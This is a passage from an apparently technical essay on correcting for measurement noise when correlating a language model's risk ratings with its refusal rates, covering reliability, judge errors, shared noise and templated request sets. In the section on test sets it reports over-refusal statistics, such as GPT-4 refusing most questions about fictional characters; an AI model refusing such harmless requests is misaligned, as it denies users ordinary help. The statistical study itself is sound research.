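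The noise variance of a refusal label, p(1 − p), rises until the refusal probability p reaches one half and then falls. The check in step 4 tests for noise that steadily increases or decreases with the score. On a list with equal numbers of rarely refused and usually refused requests, the rise and fall cancel, so the rank correlation is about zero and the check misses a clear violation of the assumption.

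This would do little harm in the invented study. With two labels per request, the standard error of the reliability is 0.061, while the normal model implies 0.053. The upper bound would be too low about 13 percent of the time instead of 10. The mismatch is much worse on the list that the model refuses 95 percent of the time, where the standard error is 0.14 and the normal model implies 0.055. But nearly all the refusal rates on that list are on the falling side of the curve, so the rank correlation would be about −0.78 and the check would detect the problem.

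The blind spot therefore seems to matter least in the cases where it occurs. A researcher with refusal data can avoid the question by always calculating the resampled bound, which takes little computing time for a few hundred requests.

### Other ways to remove the noise

One method that doesn't calculate a reliability uses covariances between different replicates. The covariance between two ratings of the same request estimates the variance of the expected ratings, because the noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the other. The covariance between two refusal labels likewise estimates the variance of the refusal probabilities, and the covariance between ratings and labels needs no adjustment. In the invented study, two ratings correlate at 0.80, two labels at 0.50, and a rating and a label at 0.44. The estimate is 0.44/√(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.70, as before.

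This is Spearman's correction in another form, and it has the same weakness. In Li and Ni's simulations with low reliability and at most 50 units, it gave an impossible or undefined value in 48 to 68 percent of runs. With 500 units, it did so in 6 percent.

Economists often treat a duplicate measurement as an instrument, a variable related to the true value of a predictor but not to the noise in its measurement. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the refusal probability rises with each extra point of expected risk. An ordinary regression divides the covariance of ratings and refusals by the variance of the ratings, which noise inflates. The instrumental version replaces that variance with the covariance between two ratings of the same request. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) developed simple techniques for experiments with repeated measures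 and applied them to surveys of Caltech students. Accounting for measurement error substantially changed the results of the three classic experiments it repeated. Its estimator uses each of two measurements as the instrument for the other and combines the results. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) applied this estimator to several measures of willingness to take risks from 4,282 Dutch residents and found that it improved correlations.

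The same approach works for a sampled proportion such as a refusal rate. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) estimated the toxic share of the posts that social media users saw, and used the share in one half of the posts as an instrument for the share in the other half. A researcher could split ten response samples into two groups of five and do the same.

Jerzak and Jessee (2025) warn in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* that instruments can give biased results for traits that researchers can't observe directly, sometimes more biased than a regression that ignores the noise. Standardizing the measurements is one cause of this bias. Suppose the refusal probabilities are known exactly and the researcher rescales each set of single ratings to a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary regression slope, in standard deviations, would be 0.63, and the instrumental slope would be 0.63/0.80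 = 0.78, which is too high by about as much as the ordinary slope is too low. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the ratings on their original scale, or by using a correction designed for correlations, as Jerzak and Jessee do with split samples.

A hierarchical model assigns each request an expected rating and a refusal probability, and estimates the correlation between them across requests. It treats the observed ratings as noisy measurements of the expected rating, and the number of refusals as binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Unlike the formula, it gives the refusal labels the right noise variance at every probability, can't return a correlation above 1, and allows different numbers of samples for different requests.

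The drawback is that the researcher has to choose a distribution for the expected ratings and refusal probabilities. A normal distribution for the log odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), is a common choice, but it may fit badly if the model refuses many of the requests every time. In a Bayesian version, the result also depends on the prior, which describes the correlations the researcher considered plausible beforehand. When reliability is low, the data contain little information about the correlation, so the prior largely determines the estimate. The estimate can then look more informative than it is because it lies between −1 and 1.

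### Ranks and log odds

The correlations discussed so far are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line. Many studies report Spearman's correlation instead, which replaces each value with its rank. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends reporting both. If the Pearson correlation is clearly higher, the relationship depends largely on items at the ends of the scale. In a study of refusals, the ratings might separate bread recipes from bomb instructions but not one borderline request from another.

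Spearman's correction doesn't apply exactly to his rank correlation. Noise can only move the highest-ranked request down and the lowest-ranked one up, so the errors in the ranks don't average to zero for every request. Ties are also a problem. With one label per request, half the requests in the invented study share one rank and the other half share another. A researcher who wants a rank correlation can draw more samples until the correction hardly matters, or simulate expected ratings and refusal probabilities from a fitted hierarchical model and rank those.

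A rank correlation has the advantage of staying the same under any strictly increasing transformation, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes, so it is the same for refusal probabilities and their log odds. A Pearson correlation can differ between the two because it depends on the distances between values. On the probability scale, 0.50 and 0.90 are much further apart than 0.90 and 0.99, but in log odds the distances are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.4. If risk ratings keep rising when the model already refuses nearly every time, the relationship may be closer to a straight line in log odds.

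Log odds are hard to estimate from samples, however. A request refused in ten of ten samples has infinite estimated log odds, and the usual remedy is to add half a refusal and half a compliance to the counts. The highest possible estimate from ten samples is then log(10.5/0.5), or 3.0. A request with a refusal probability of 0.99 has true log odds of 4.6, so its estimate is always too low. Because the noise doesn't average to zero, Spearman's formula no longer applies. For a simple correction, the researcher should use refusal rates as they are. If log odds suit the question better, a hierarchical model can estimate them without first converting each request's rate.

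### Intervals for a corrected correlation

Correcting the correlation makes the estimate less biased but less precise. With 200 independent requests, an observed correlation of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.057. The correction divides both the correlation and its standard error by 0.632, which raises the standard error to 0.090. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected correlation runs from 0.52 to 0.88. With five ratings and ten responses per request, the interval would run from 0.61 to 0.79.

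These intervals treat the reliabilities as known. To include the uncertainty in the reliabilities, the researcher can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, with replacement, and keep all the ratings and labels of each one.
2. Calculate both reliabilities, the observed correlation and the corrected correlation from this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the corrected correlations.

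The bootstrap assumes that requests are independent, but requests made from the same template may not be. It also becomes unstable when some of the resampled sets have reliabilities close to zero.

A Fieller interval includes every possible true correlation that, after shrinkage by the estimated reliabilities, would be consistent with the observed one. This avoids dividing by an uncertain number. In Li and Ni's simulations, an interval of this type was cautious, containing the true value in at least 95 percent of runs when the target was 90 percent. But with a reliability of 0.20, its average width was about 1.9, and the full range from −1 to 1 is only 2 wide. The data then provide almost no information about the true correlation, and a single corrected number would hide that uncertainty.

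### Do a model's own answers need correcting?

Recent studies of language models differ on which side of a correlation to correct. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used data from 272 Taiwanese students. They gave models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict the same student's answers to six others. They then compared the correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers with those in the students' answers. The correlations were stronger in the larger models' answers than in the students'.

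Noise in the students' answers could explain this by making the human correlations too weak. Hsu and colleagues therefore corrected the human correlations but not the models', reasoning that a model's answers have no comparable measurement error. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the corrected human ones, as measured by a regression slope. They contrast this with earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found slopes near 1 after a similar correction and concluded that the models were filtering out human noise.

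The result depended heavily on the reliabilities. When Hsu and colleagues repeated the correction for 16 shorter scales, some with only two questions and reliabilities as low as 0.30, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, so the models seemed to understate the human correlations. With only the five scales that had reliabilities of at least 0.80, the slopes were between 1.22 and 1.36. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to poor reliability estimates for the short scales, which is reasonable. But the cutoff also reduced the number of correlations from about 120 to 10, so the choice of scales may have contributed.

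Hsu and colleagues were right not to correct the models' side for sampling noise. They always used the answer with the highest probability, so asking again would have produced the same answer. The case for not correcting the models' side is weaker for noise that comes from differences between questions. Hsu and colleagues estimated the students' reliability from how consistently the students answered different questions on the same scale. A model's answers can also vary between questions, and a researcher could estimate its reliability in the same way.

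*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which compares scores computed from people's writing with clinical questionnaires, also corrects for noise in only one measure, but for a different reason. It leaves the computed scores uncorrected because their reliability is uncertain, and using a wrong reliability value could inflate the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, which takes both of its measures from the network, corrects for noise in both.

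Sampled ratings and refusal labels both need correcting for sampling noise, but ratings calculated from token probabilities need almost no such correction. In the psycholinguistic guide cited above, using these probabilities instead of the model's written answers raised correlations by up to 0.10. Correcting only one measure is still useful if the researcher describes the result accurately. In the invented study with one rating and one label, correcting only the labels gives 0.63, which is the correlation between a single rating and the refusal probability.

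### How to spend 2,000 responses

A researcher who can collect 2,000 responses could send 2,000 requests once each or 200 requests ten times each. The table compares five designs, using the reliabilities from the invented study and five ratings per request. It assumes independent requests and known reliabilities, and uses the standard error formula for normal data.

| Requests | Responses per request | Expected observed correlation | Standard error after correction |
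|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.027 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.058 |

Using more requests with fewer responses to each makes the corrected correlation more precise, even though the observed correlation is further from 0.70. Each new request adds information about the relationship, while another response to the same request only improves one data point. This comparison leaves out the number of ratings, which is 10,000 for 2,000 requests and 1,000 for 200. With a single rating per request, the standard error for 2,000 requests would be 0.028, well below the 0.044 for 200 requests.

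But the researcher cannot estimate the reliability of the labels from the 2,000 single responses. The researcher would know that the observed correlation is close to 0.48 and could correct for noise in the ratings, but the label reliability could be anything from about 0.25 to 1, so the true correlation could be anything from 0.49 to 1. The standard error of 0.025 applies only if the researcher knows the label reliability.

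Repeating only a few requests isn't enough to estimate label reliability well. Suppose the researcher sends 1,800 requests once and another 100 twice. The reliability estimate comes from only the 100 repeated requests and has a standard error of about 0.09, which raises the standard error of the corrected correlation to about 0.066. This is worse than sending 200 requests ten times each.

Collecting two responses for each of 1,000 requests avoids this problem. If the relationship is linear, estimating the label reliability from the same pairs of responses adds only about 0.001 to the standard error of 0.027. On a list where refusal probabilities vary less, the best number of responses per request would be higher.

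The advantage of more requests in the table depends on each request being independent. Writing 1,000 different requests takes much more work than writing 200, and a researcher who reaches 1,000 by changing a few words in existing requests gains less precision than the table shows. If a list of 200 requests can't easily be extended, it is still worth spending the remaining budget on more responses. Going from two to ten responses per request lowers the standard error from about 0.061 to 0.044 and makes the result depend less on the correction. Ten responses per request also make the shape of the relationship visible in a scatterplot of individual requests, which two responses can't do.

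## Shared errors, judge errors and regressions on two ratings

Spearman's formula assumes that the noise in the ratings is independent of the noise in the refusal labels. If the two measures share noise, the shared noise adds to their correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities enlarges that added part. The formula also doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on some requests than on others, or for noise in two ratings used together to predict refusals.

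### What shared noise adds to the correlation

Suppose that a rating that is too high by chance tends to go with a refusal that also happens by chance. The covariance of the observed values is then the covariance of the target values plus the covariance of the noise. Write R₁ for the reliability of the ratings, R₂ for the reliability of the refusal rates, and "noise correlation" for the correlation between the noise in the two measures. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

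observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂) + noise correlation × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

Spearman's correction divides both terms by √(R₁R₂), so

corrected correlation = true correlation + noise correlation × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)/(R₁R₂))

In the invented study, with one rating and one label per request, the last square root is 0.5. The table shows the results for four noise correlations.

| Noise correlation | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
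|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

With a noise correlation of 0.3, the shared noise adds 0.09 to the observed correlation and 0.15 to the corrected one. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) describes the same pattern, in which correlated errors raise the observed correlation if their correlation has the same sign as the true one and lower it otherwise. The increase is relative to the result with independent noise, so the observed correlation can still be below the true one. Every observed value in the table is below 0.70, so a researcher would see nothing suspicious before making the correction.

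Collecting the rating and the response in one context can easily produce shared noise. Suppose a model rates the risk of a request as 3 half the time and 7 half the time. If it refuses 35 percent of the time after writing a 3 and 65 percent after writing a 7, the noise in the rating and the noise in the refusal label have a correlation of 0.3 for this request.

Li and Ni simulated this problem with a true correlation of 0.70 and two replicates of each measure. A single replicate had a reliability of 0.50. The estimate rose by 0.15 when the noise correlation was 0.3 and by 0.29 when it was 0.6. The formula gives 0.15 and 0.30. The increase halved each time the number of replicates doubled, because averaging reduces shared noise as well as separate noise.

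The simplest remedy is to collect ratings and responses in separate contexts. If a researcher has already collected them together, with at least two contexts per request, pairing each rating with the refusal label from a different context removes the shared noise. Comparing the same-context and different-context correlations also shows how much the shared noise changed the result. In the invented study with a noise correlation of 0.3, pairs from the same context would correlate at 0.54 and pairs from different contexts at 0.44. But re-pairing can't correct for a change in the model's behavior. If writing a rating makes the model more cautious, the measured refusal rate is that of a model that has just rated the request, which isn't how users encounter it.

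Li and Ni similarly took their two scores of image difficulty from different training runs. Scores from the same run share some noise. The corrected correlation was 0.88 with different runs and 0.94 with the same runs. Shared noise may explain the gap, but it could also be due to chance, since estimates from different runs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 depending on which runs they paired.

### Judges with constant error rates

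Separate contexts don't prevent the judge from mislabeling responses. Suppose it labels a compliant response "refuse" with probability a and a refusal "comply" with probability b, and both probabilities are the same for every request. For a request with refusal probability p,

expected refusal rate = a + (1 − a − b)p

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to correct a model's overall score. Because the relationship is a straight line, the expected refusal rate has the same correlation with the expected rating as p does, as long as a + b is less than 1.

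But the labels become less reliable. One of Lee and colleagues' examples has error rates of 30 and 10 percent. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.10, the expected refusal rate can only range from 0.30 to 0.90, and its variance across requests is 36 percent of the variance of p. The table shows how this affects the labels in the invented study.

| Judge | Reliability of one label | Responses per request for a reliability of 0.90 |
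|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50 | 9 |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.05 | 0.41 | 14 |
| a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | 0.19 | 39 |

Spearman's formula still works if the researcher estimates reliability from the judge's labels on different responses to the same request, because that estimate includes the judge's mistakes. With one rating and one label from the worst judge in the table, the observed correlation would be 0.27, and dividing by √(0.80 × 0.19) would recover 0.70. Using the error-free judge's reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.19 would give only 0.43.

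Constant errors do bias the overall refusal rate. In the invented study, the worst judge would report 60 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. To correct this, Lee and colleagues subtract a from the reported rate and divide by 1 − a − b, which gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. The correction requires estimating a and b from responses that people have also labeled. By their variance formula, a 95 percent confidence interval 10 percentage points wide would take about 640 human-labeled responses here, half of them refusals, even with unlimited labels from the judge. They suggest starting with ten of each type and then adding more of whichever type reduces the uncertainty most.

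A researcher can't safely reuse a and b from another study. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether 600 answers were correct. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so a decrease in one type of mistake was mostly offset by an increase in the other.

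A correlation reveals little about such differences. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, yet the two models correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53.

### Verdicts that change between runs

As Larsen's checks showed, a judge can also give different labels to the same response. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its grader, the model that decides whether a response passes, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on a single item disagreed up to about 50 percent of the time.

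Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. The verdict on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed even when the grader always had to choose the most probable token. A single run therefore can't establish whether a borderline response passed. Because these items were borderline, the results don't show how often verdicts change on an ordinary list.

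Averaging reduces random changes of this kind. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the mean scores and the intended levels of sycophancy hardly changed. This was an easy test because the levels were far apart.

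*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which had judges choose the safer of two responses, also found that verdicts changed at temperature 0 and recommends averaging repeated runs. It suggests that some verdicts changed because the two responses were about equally safe. In a study of refusals, labeling new responses is usually more useful than relabeling old ones, because it averages out the randomness of both the model and the judge.

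### Judges whose errors depend on the request

Taking more samples doesn't correct the bias that arises when the judge makes more mistakes on requests that look harmful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model rates 100 requests as high risk and 100 as low risk, and that its refusal probabilities follow the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution in both groups. The true correlation between rating and refusal probability is zero. But the judge labels 20 percent of compliant responses to high-risk requests as refusals and makes no other mistakes. The average measured refusal rate would be 0.60 for high-risk requests and 0.50 for low-risk ones, giving a correlation of 0.15 even with unlimited samples. With 200 requests, that is about two standard errors from zero.

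Blocks by a provider's separate classifier have a similar effect if the researcher counts them as refusals, since the classifier is more likely to block requests that look harmful. Other errors can weaken the correlation, such as when a judge labels a refusal "comply" because it discusses a dangerous topic at length.

Using the same model to rate the requests and judge the responses makes such errors more likely. If the model treats questions about locks as especially dangerous, it will give them high ratings, and as a judge it may label a cautious but helpful answer to one of them a refusal. It would make the same mistake every time, so the labels would look reliable, and rating and judging in separate contexts wouldn't remove the error.

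A different judge model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Judges of refusals may share fewer errors, but agreement between models, including the 89 percent agreement between Larsen's two judges, is weak evidence that their labels are right.

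Errors tied to particular items can be large. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, disagreements between judges about particular essays made up 14.3 percent of the variance, compared with 7.8 percent for noise between repeated calls. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the noise between them. Adjusting each judge's average using 100 human-scored essays lowered the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

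To detect errors that depend on the request, the researcher needs human labels for responses across the whole range of risk ratings. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) makes a similar recommendation for medical data in which both variables contain related errors. Its method requires a second measurement of at least some cases, with independent errors that average to zero. Human labels have independent errors only if the labelers don't make the same mistakes as the judge, so they should not see the judge's labels or the model's ratings.

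The researcher can then estimate a and b separately for low-risk and high-risk requests and correct each group's refusal rates. In the example above, a is 0.20 for high-risk requests and b is zero, so their average refusal rate of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50, the same as for low-risk requests.

Estimating the judge's error rate on compliant responses can take many human labels. If the rate is 20 percent, estimating it with a standard error of 4 points takes 100 compliant responses. If the model refuses 90 percent of the time in the high-risk group, people would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen responses from that group to find 100 compliant ones. It may take less work to reduce the errors by hiding the request from the judge, although the judge then can't tell whether a vague response answers it.

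### Two noisy ratings in one regression

To find out whether refusals depend more on risk or on benefit, a researcher can fit a regression with both ratings. Each rating's weight is the expected change in refusal probability when that rating rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Independent noise in the ratings always shrinks the weight toward zero when there is only one predictor, but it can make one of the weights larger when there are two correlated predictors.

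This example is separate from the invented study, and its figures are also illustrative. Suppose we know the refusal probability exactly and measure it in standard deviations. The true weights are +0.5 for risk and −0.5 for benefit, so the two matter equally. The expected ratings correlate at −0.6, because the model tends to rate risky requests as less beneficial. The risk ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the benefit ratings 0.5.

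The true correlation between risk and refusal is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, and the true correlation between benefit and refusal is −0.80. Noise shrinks all three correlations:

- Risk and refusal: 0.80 × √0.9 = 0.759
- Benefit and refusal: −0.80 × √0.5 = −0.566
- Risk and benefit: −0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = −0.402

Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the risk and benefit ratings, C their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ their covariances with refusal. The regression weights are

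risk weight = (V₂c₁ − Cc₂)/(V₁V₂ − C²)

benefit weight = (V₁c₂ − Cc₁)/(V₁V₂ − C²)

With both observed ratings scaled to a variance of 1, the covariances equal the correlations above. The risk weight is (0.759 − 0.402 × 0.566)/(1 − 0.402²) = 0.63 and the benefit weight is (−0.566 + 0.402 × 0.759)/(1 − 0.402²) = −0.31, so risk wrongly looks twice as important as benefit.

This happens because the risk rating contains information about the expected benefit. When the benefit rating is noisy, the more reliable risk rating partly substitutes for it in the regression, so the risk weight includes part of the effect of benefit.

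The same problem can make a rating look important even if it has no effect once the other rating is known. If the true weights were 0 for risk and −0.8 for benefit, the estimated weights would be about +0.27 and −0.46. With 200 independent requests, the estimated risk weight would be more than four standard errors from zero. Collecting more requests would shrink the standard errors but wouldn't correct the estimates.

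### Correcting both weights

*mecor* (2021), which describes software for correcting regressions, treats the case of one noisy predictor and one measured without error. The estimated weights then equal the true weights multiplied by a matrix, so an error in one predictor can change the weight of the other. When both predictors are noisy, the researcher can correct the covariance matrix, which contains V₁, V₂ and C:

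1. Estimate the noise variance of each rating from repeated ratings. With the observed ratings scaled to a variance of 1, it is 0.1 for risk and 0.5 for benefit.
2. Subtract these from V₁ and V₂, leaving 0.9 and 0.5. Independent noise doesn't affect the covariances, so they stay the same.
3. Calculate the weights again. They are now 0.53 for risk and −0.71 for benefit.
4. Multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its expected rating, √0.9 or √0.5, to express it per standard deviation of the expected ratings. The results are +0.50 and −0.50.

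The correction is sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. If the researcher estimated the reliability of the benefit ratings as 0.40 instead of 0.50, the corrected weights would be +0.36 for risk and −0.65 for benefit, and benefit would look nearly twice as important as risk. With 200 requests rated twice each, an estimate that low is about two standard errors below the correct value, so it is uncommon but possible.

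The problem gets worse as the correlation between the expected ratings approaches −1. Subtracting the noise then leaves V₁V₂ − C² close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce very large weights. If V₁V₂ − C² is negative, no set of expected ratings could have produced the corrected matrix. The data then contain too little information to separate the effects of risk and benefit, and the researcher should report this instead of a pair of weights.

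The correction also assumes that refusal probability changes linearly with each rating, which is unlikely when that probability is near 0 or 1. Repeating the ratings is safer than relying on a large correction. If the researcher averaged five ratings of each type, the uncorrected weights in the example would be +0.56 and −0.43. Since benefit ratings are much noisier here, the researcher should repeat those first.

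### Asking for benefit and risk in one prompt

People tend to judge risky activities as less beneficial, although many risky things are very useful. According to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, earlier research found that people rated motorcycles and nuclear power high in risk and low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this pattern to how good or bad people felt about each hazard.

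Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested the explanation by giving people favorable information about an activity, and people then rated it as more beneficial and less risky. The inverse relationship became stronger under time pressure. Finucane and colleagues called the mechanism the affect heuristic, meaning that people consult an overall feeling instead of assessing risk and benefit separately.

If language models do something similar, asking for both ratings in one prompt could create shared noise. A model that happens to give a low benefit rating in one context may then give a higher risk rating consistent with it. The noise in the two ratings would correlate negatively and exaggerate the inverse relationship. If the noise correlated at −0.5 in the regression example, the uncorrected weights would be +0.64 and −0.24. The researcher would also have to subtract the noise covariance from C,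 and estimating that covariance requires repeated pairs of ratings.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had 602 Swedish adults rate 64 activities. Some rated only risk, some only benefit and some both. Across activities, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both and at −0.86 when different people rated each, so the inverse relationship doesn't depend on asking the same people both questions. But averaging over nearly 200 people per group removes most of the noise in individual answers, including any that the two ratings share, so the comparison can't show whether asking both questions together creates shared noise.

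The averages also overstate how closely one person's ratings are related. Among people who rated both, each person's correlation across activities averaged −0.50. Correlations across people are weaker still. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey about illegal file sharing, found −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. A researcher shouldn't expect a single model's ratings to correlate at −0.85 just because group averages do.

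No published study seems to have tested for the inverse relationship between risk and benefit in language models' ratings. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) examines the related question of how strongly a model's decisions respond to the risk it perceives.

The closest evidence comes from Sunkavalli's essay graders. When a model scored five skills in one call, the scores were more alike than the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity could explain, which psychologists call a halo effect. Scoring each skill in a separate call lowered the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. The analysis was exploratory and used inexpensive models, but it suggests that a shared call can create much of the similarity between ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a separate call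 for each criterion in its main runs to avoid halo effects.

A researcher could test this with 200 requests by asking for both ratings in one prompt and running that prompt twice per request, each time in a fresh context. If benefit and risk ratings from the same context correlate more negatively than benefit ratings from one context and risk ratings from the other, the joint prompt is creating shared noise. Comparing the average ratings with those from separate prompts would show whether the joint prompt also changes the expected ratings. Until someone has done this for the model in question, asking for benefit and risk separately is safer, though it requires one extra short call per request.

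## Requests built from the same template

The standard errors given so far assume that the 200 requests are independent, but the invented study made them from 20 templates, ten from each. A model that gives "Explain how to get into a locked car" a low harm rating will probably treat the same sentence about a phone or a filing cabinet in much the same way. The ten requests then have similar ratings and refusal rates, so they provide less information about the model than ten unrelated requests would. This makes the correlation less precise than it would be with 200 independent requests. The correlation also mixes two relationships, one between templates and one within them.

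### How test sets come to contain families of requests

Writing hundreds of unrelated requests is slow, so people who build test sets usually start from a list of topics or request types and write several requests for each. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 safe requests for each of ten types that resemble dangerous requests in different ways. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another asks for private details about fictional characters. The test set also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

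Röttger and colleagues deliberately varied the vocabulary and syntax within each type, but refusals still clustered by type. GPT-4 fully refused 52 percent of the questions about fictional characters and no more than 8 percent of any other type. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused between 12 and 96 percent, depending on the type. The intraclass correlation of refusals within types, calculated from these rates, is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for Llama 2. Both figures are rough because there are only ten types, and they come from models that are now old.

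SORRY-Bench has families of related requests at two levels, by category and by original request. Xie and colleagues filled its 44 categories with requests from ten earlier collections and wrote new ones where a category had too few. They then reworded each of the 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers, which added 8,800 requests. Together, the originals and rewordings make 9,240 requests based on only 440 ideas. *AgentHarm* (2024) similarly turns 110 basic behaviors into 440 tasks.

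A more recent set, from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" to build 213 groups of four requests. In each group, one request is unanswerable, often because its target doesn't exist, one is unsafe or invades someone's privacy, and the other two are harmless versions of these. The researchers kept a group only if all six models they studied refused the first two requests and answered the harmless ones. This filter suits their study of what happens inside the models, but it would cause problems in a correlation with ratings because it removes most of the borderline requests, so nearly all the refusal rates for those models would be close to 0 or 1.

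### The design effect

If a list has m requests from each template, the usual adjustment is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

effective sample size = number of requests / design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how alike requests from the same template are. Every request counts in full if it is 0, while the ten requests from a template count as one if it is 1. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the formula to safety tests and shows that even slight similarity matters when families are large. With 25 requests per family and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

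The right intraclass correlation depends on what the researcher is estimating. For an overall refusal rate, it is that of the refusal rates. For a correlation, it is that of each request's contribution to the correlation. To calculate the contribution, express the request's rating and refusal rate as z₁ and z₂, their distances from the mean in standard deviations. With r for the observed correlation,

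contribution = z₁z₂ − r(z₁² + z₂²)/2

A request's contribution is positive if it pulls the correlation up and negative if it pulls it down, and the contributions average zero over the list. If the requests are independent, the standard error of the correlation is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of requests.

The two intraclass correlations can have opposite signs. In a matched pair like those in XSTest, the model usually answers the safe request and refuses the unsafe one, so refusals are less alike within pairs than in general. But if the safe request also gets a low risk rating and the unsafe one a high rating, both requests raise the correlation. A researcher who looked only at the refusal rates would conclude that the pairs make the result more precise, when they may make it less precise.

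If the contributions in the invented study have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 200 requests count as about 54 independent ones. With five ratings and ten responses per request, the standard error of the observed correlation of 0.65 roughly doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected correlation is 0.54 to 0.86, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 for independent requests.

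For normally distributed data, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 would mean that differences between templates account for about 60 percent of the variance in each measure. That share is plausible if the templates cover very different topics, but no published study seems to report it for ratings and refusals.

The table shows what other lists would achieve with the same intraclass correlation.

| Templates | Requests per template | Total requests | Effective sample size | Standard error of the observed correlation |
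|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 60 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 154 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.041 |

Doubling the number of requests from the same 20 templates barely raises the effective sample size, which can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the original 200 requests over 40 templates raises it far more.

Sampling more responses doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the noise in each refusal rate but the requests still come from the same 20 templates. If the data were normally distributed, unlimited ratings and responses would lower the standard error of the corrected correlation only from 0.084 to about 0.076. Part of the benefit is lost because sampling noise is independent between requests, so removing it makes requests from the same template look more alike.

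### Correlations between and within templates

An overall correlation is a weighted sum of two others. The between-template correlation relates the templates' average ratings to their average refusal probabilities. The within-template correlation relates how far each request lies above or below its own template's averages. If the same share of the variance lies between templates for both measures, then

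overall correlation = between-template correlation × share between + within-template correlation × share within

In an example separate from the invented study, the between-template correlation is 0.8, the within-template correlation is 0.2, and half the variance of each measure is between templates. The overall correlation is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

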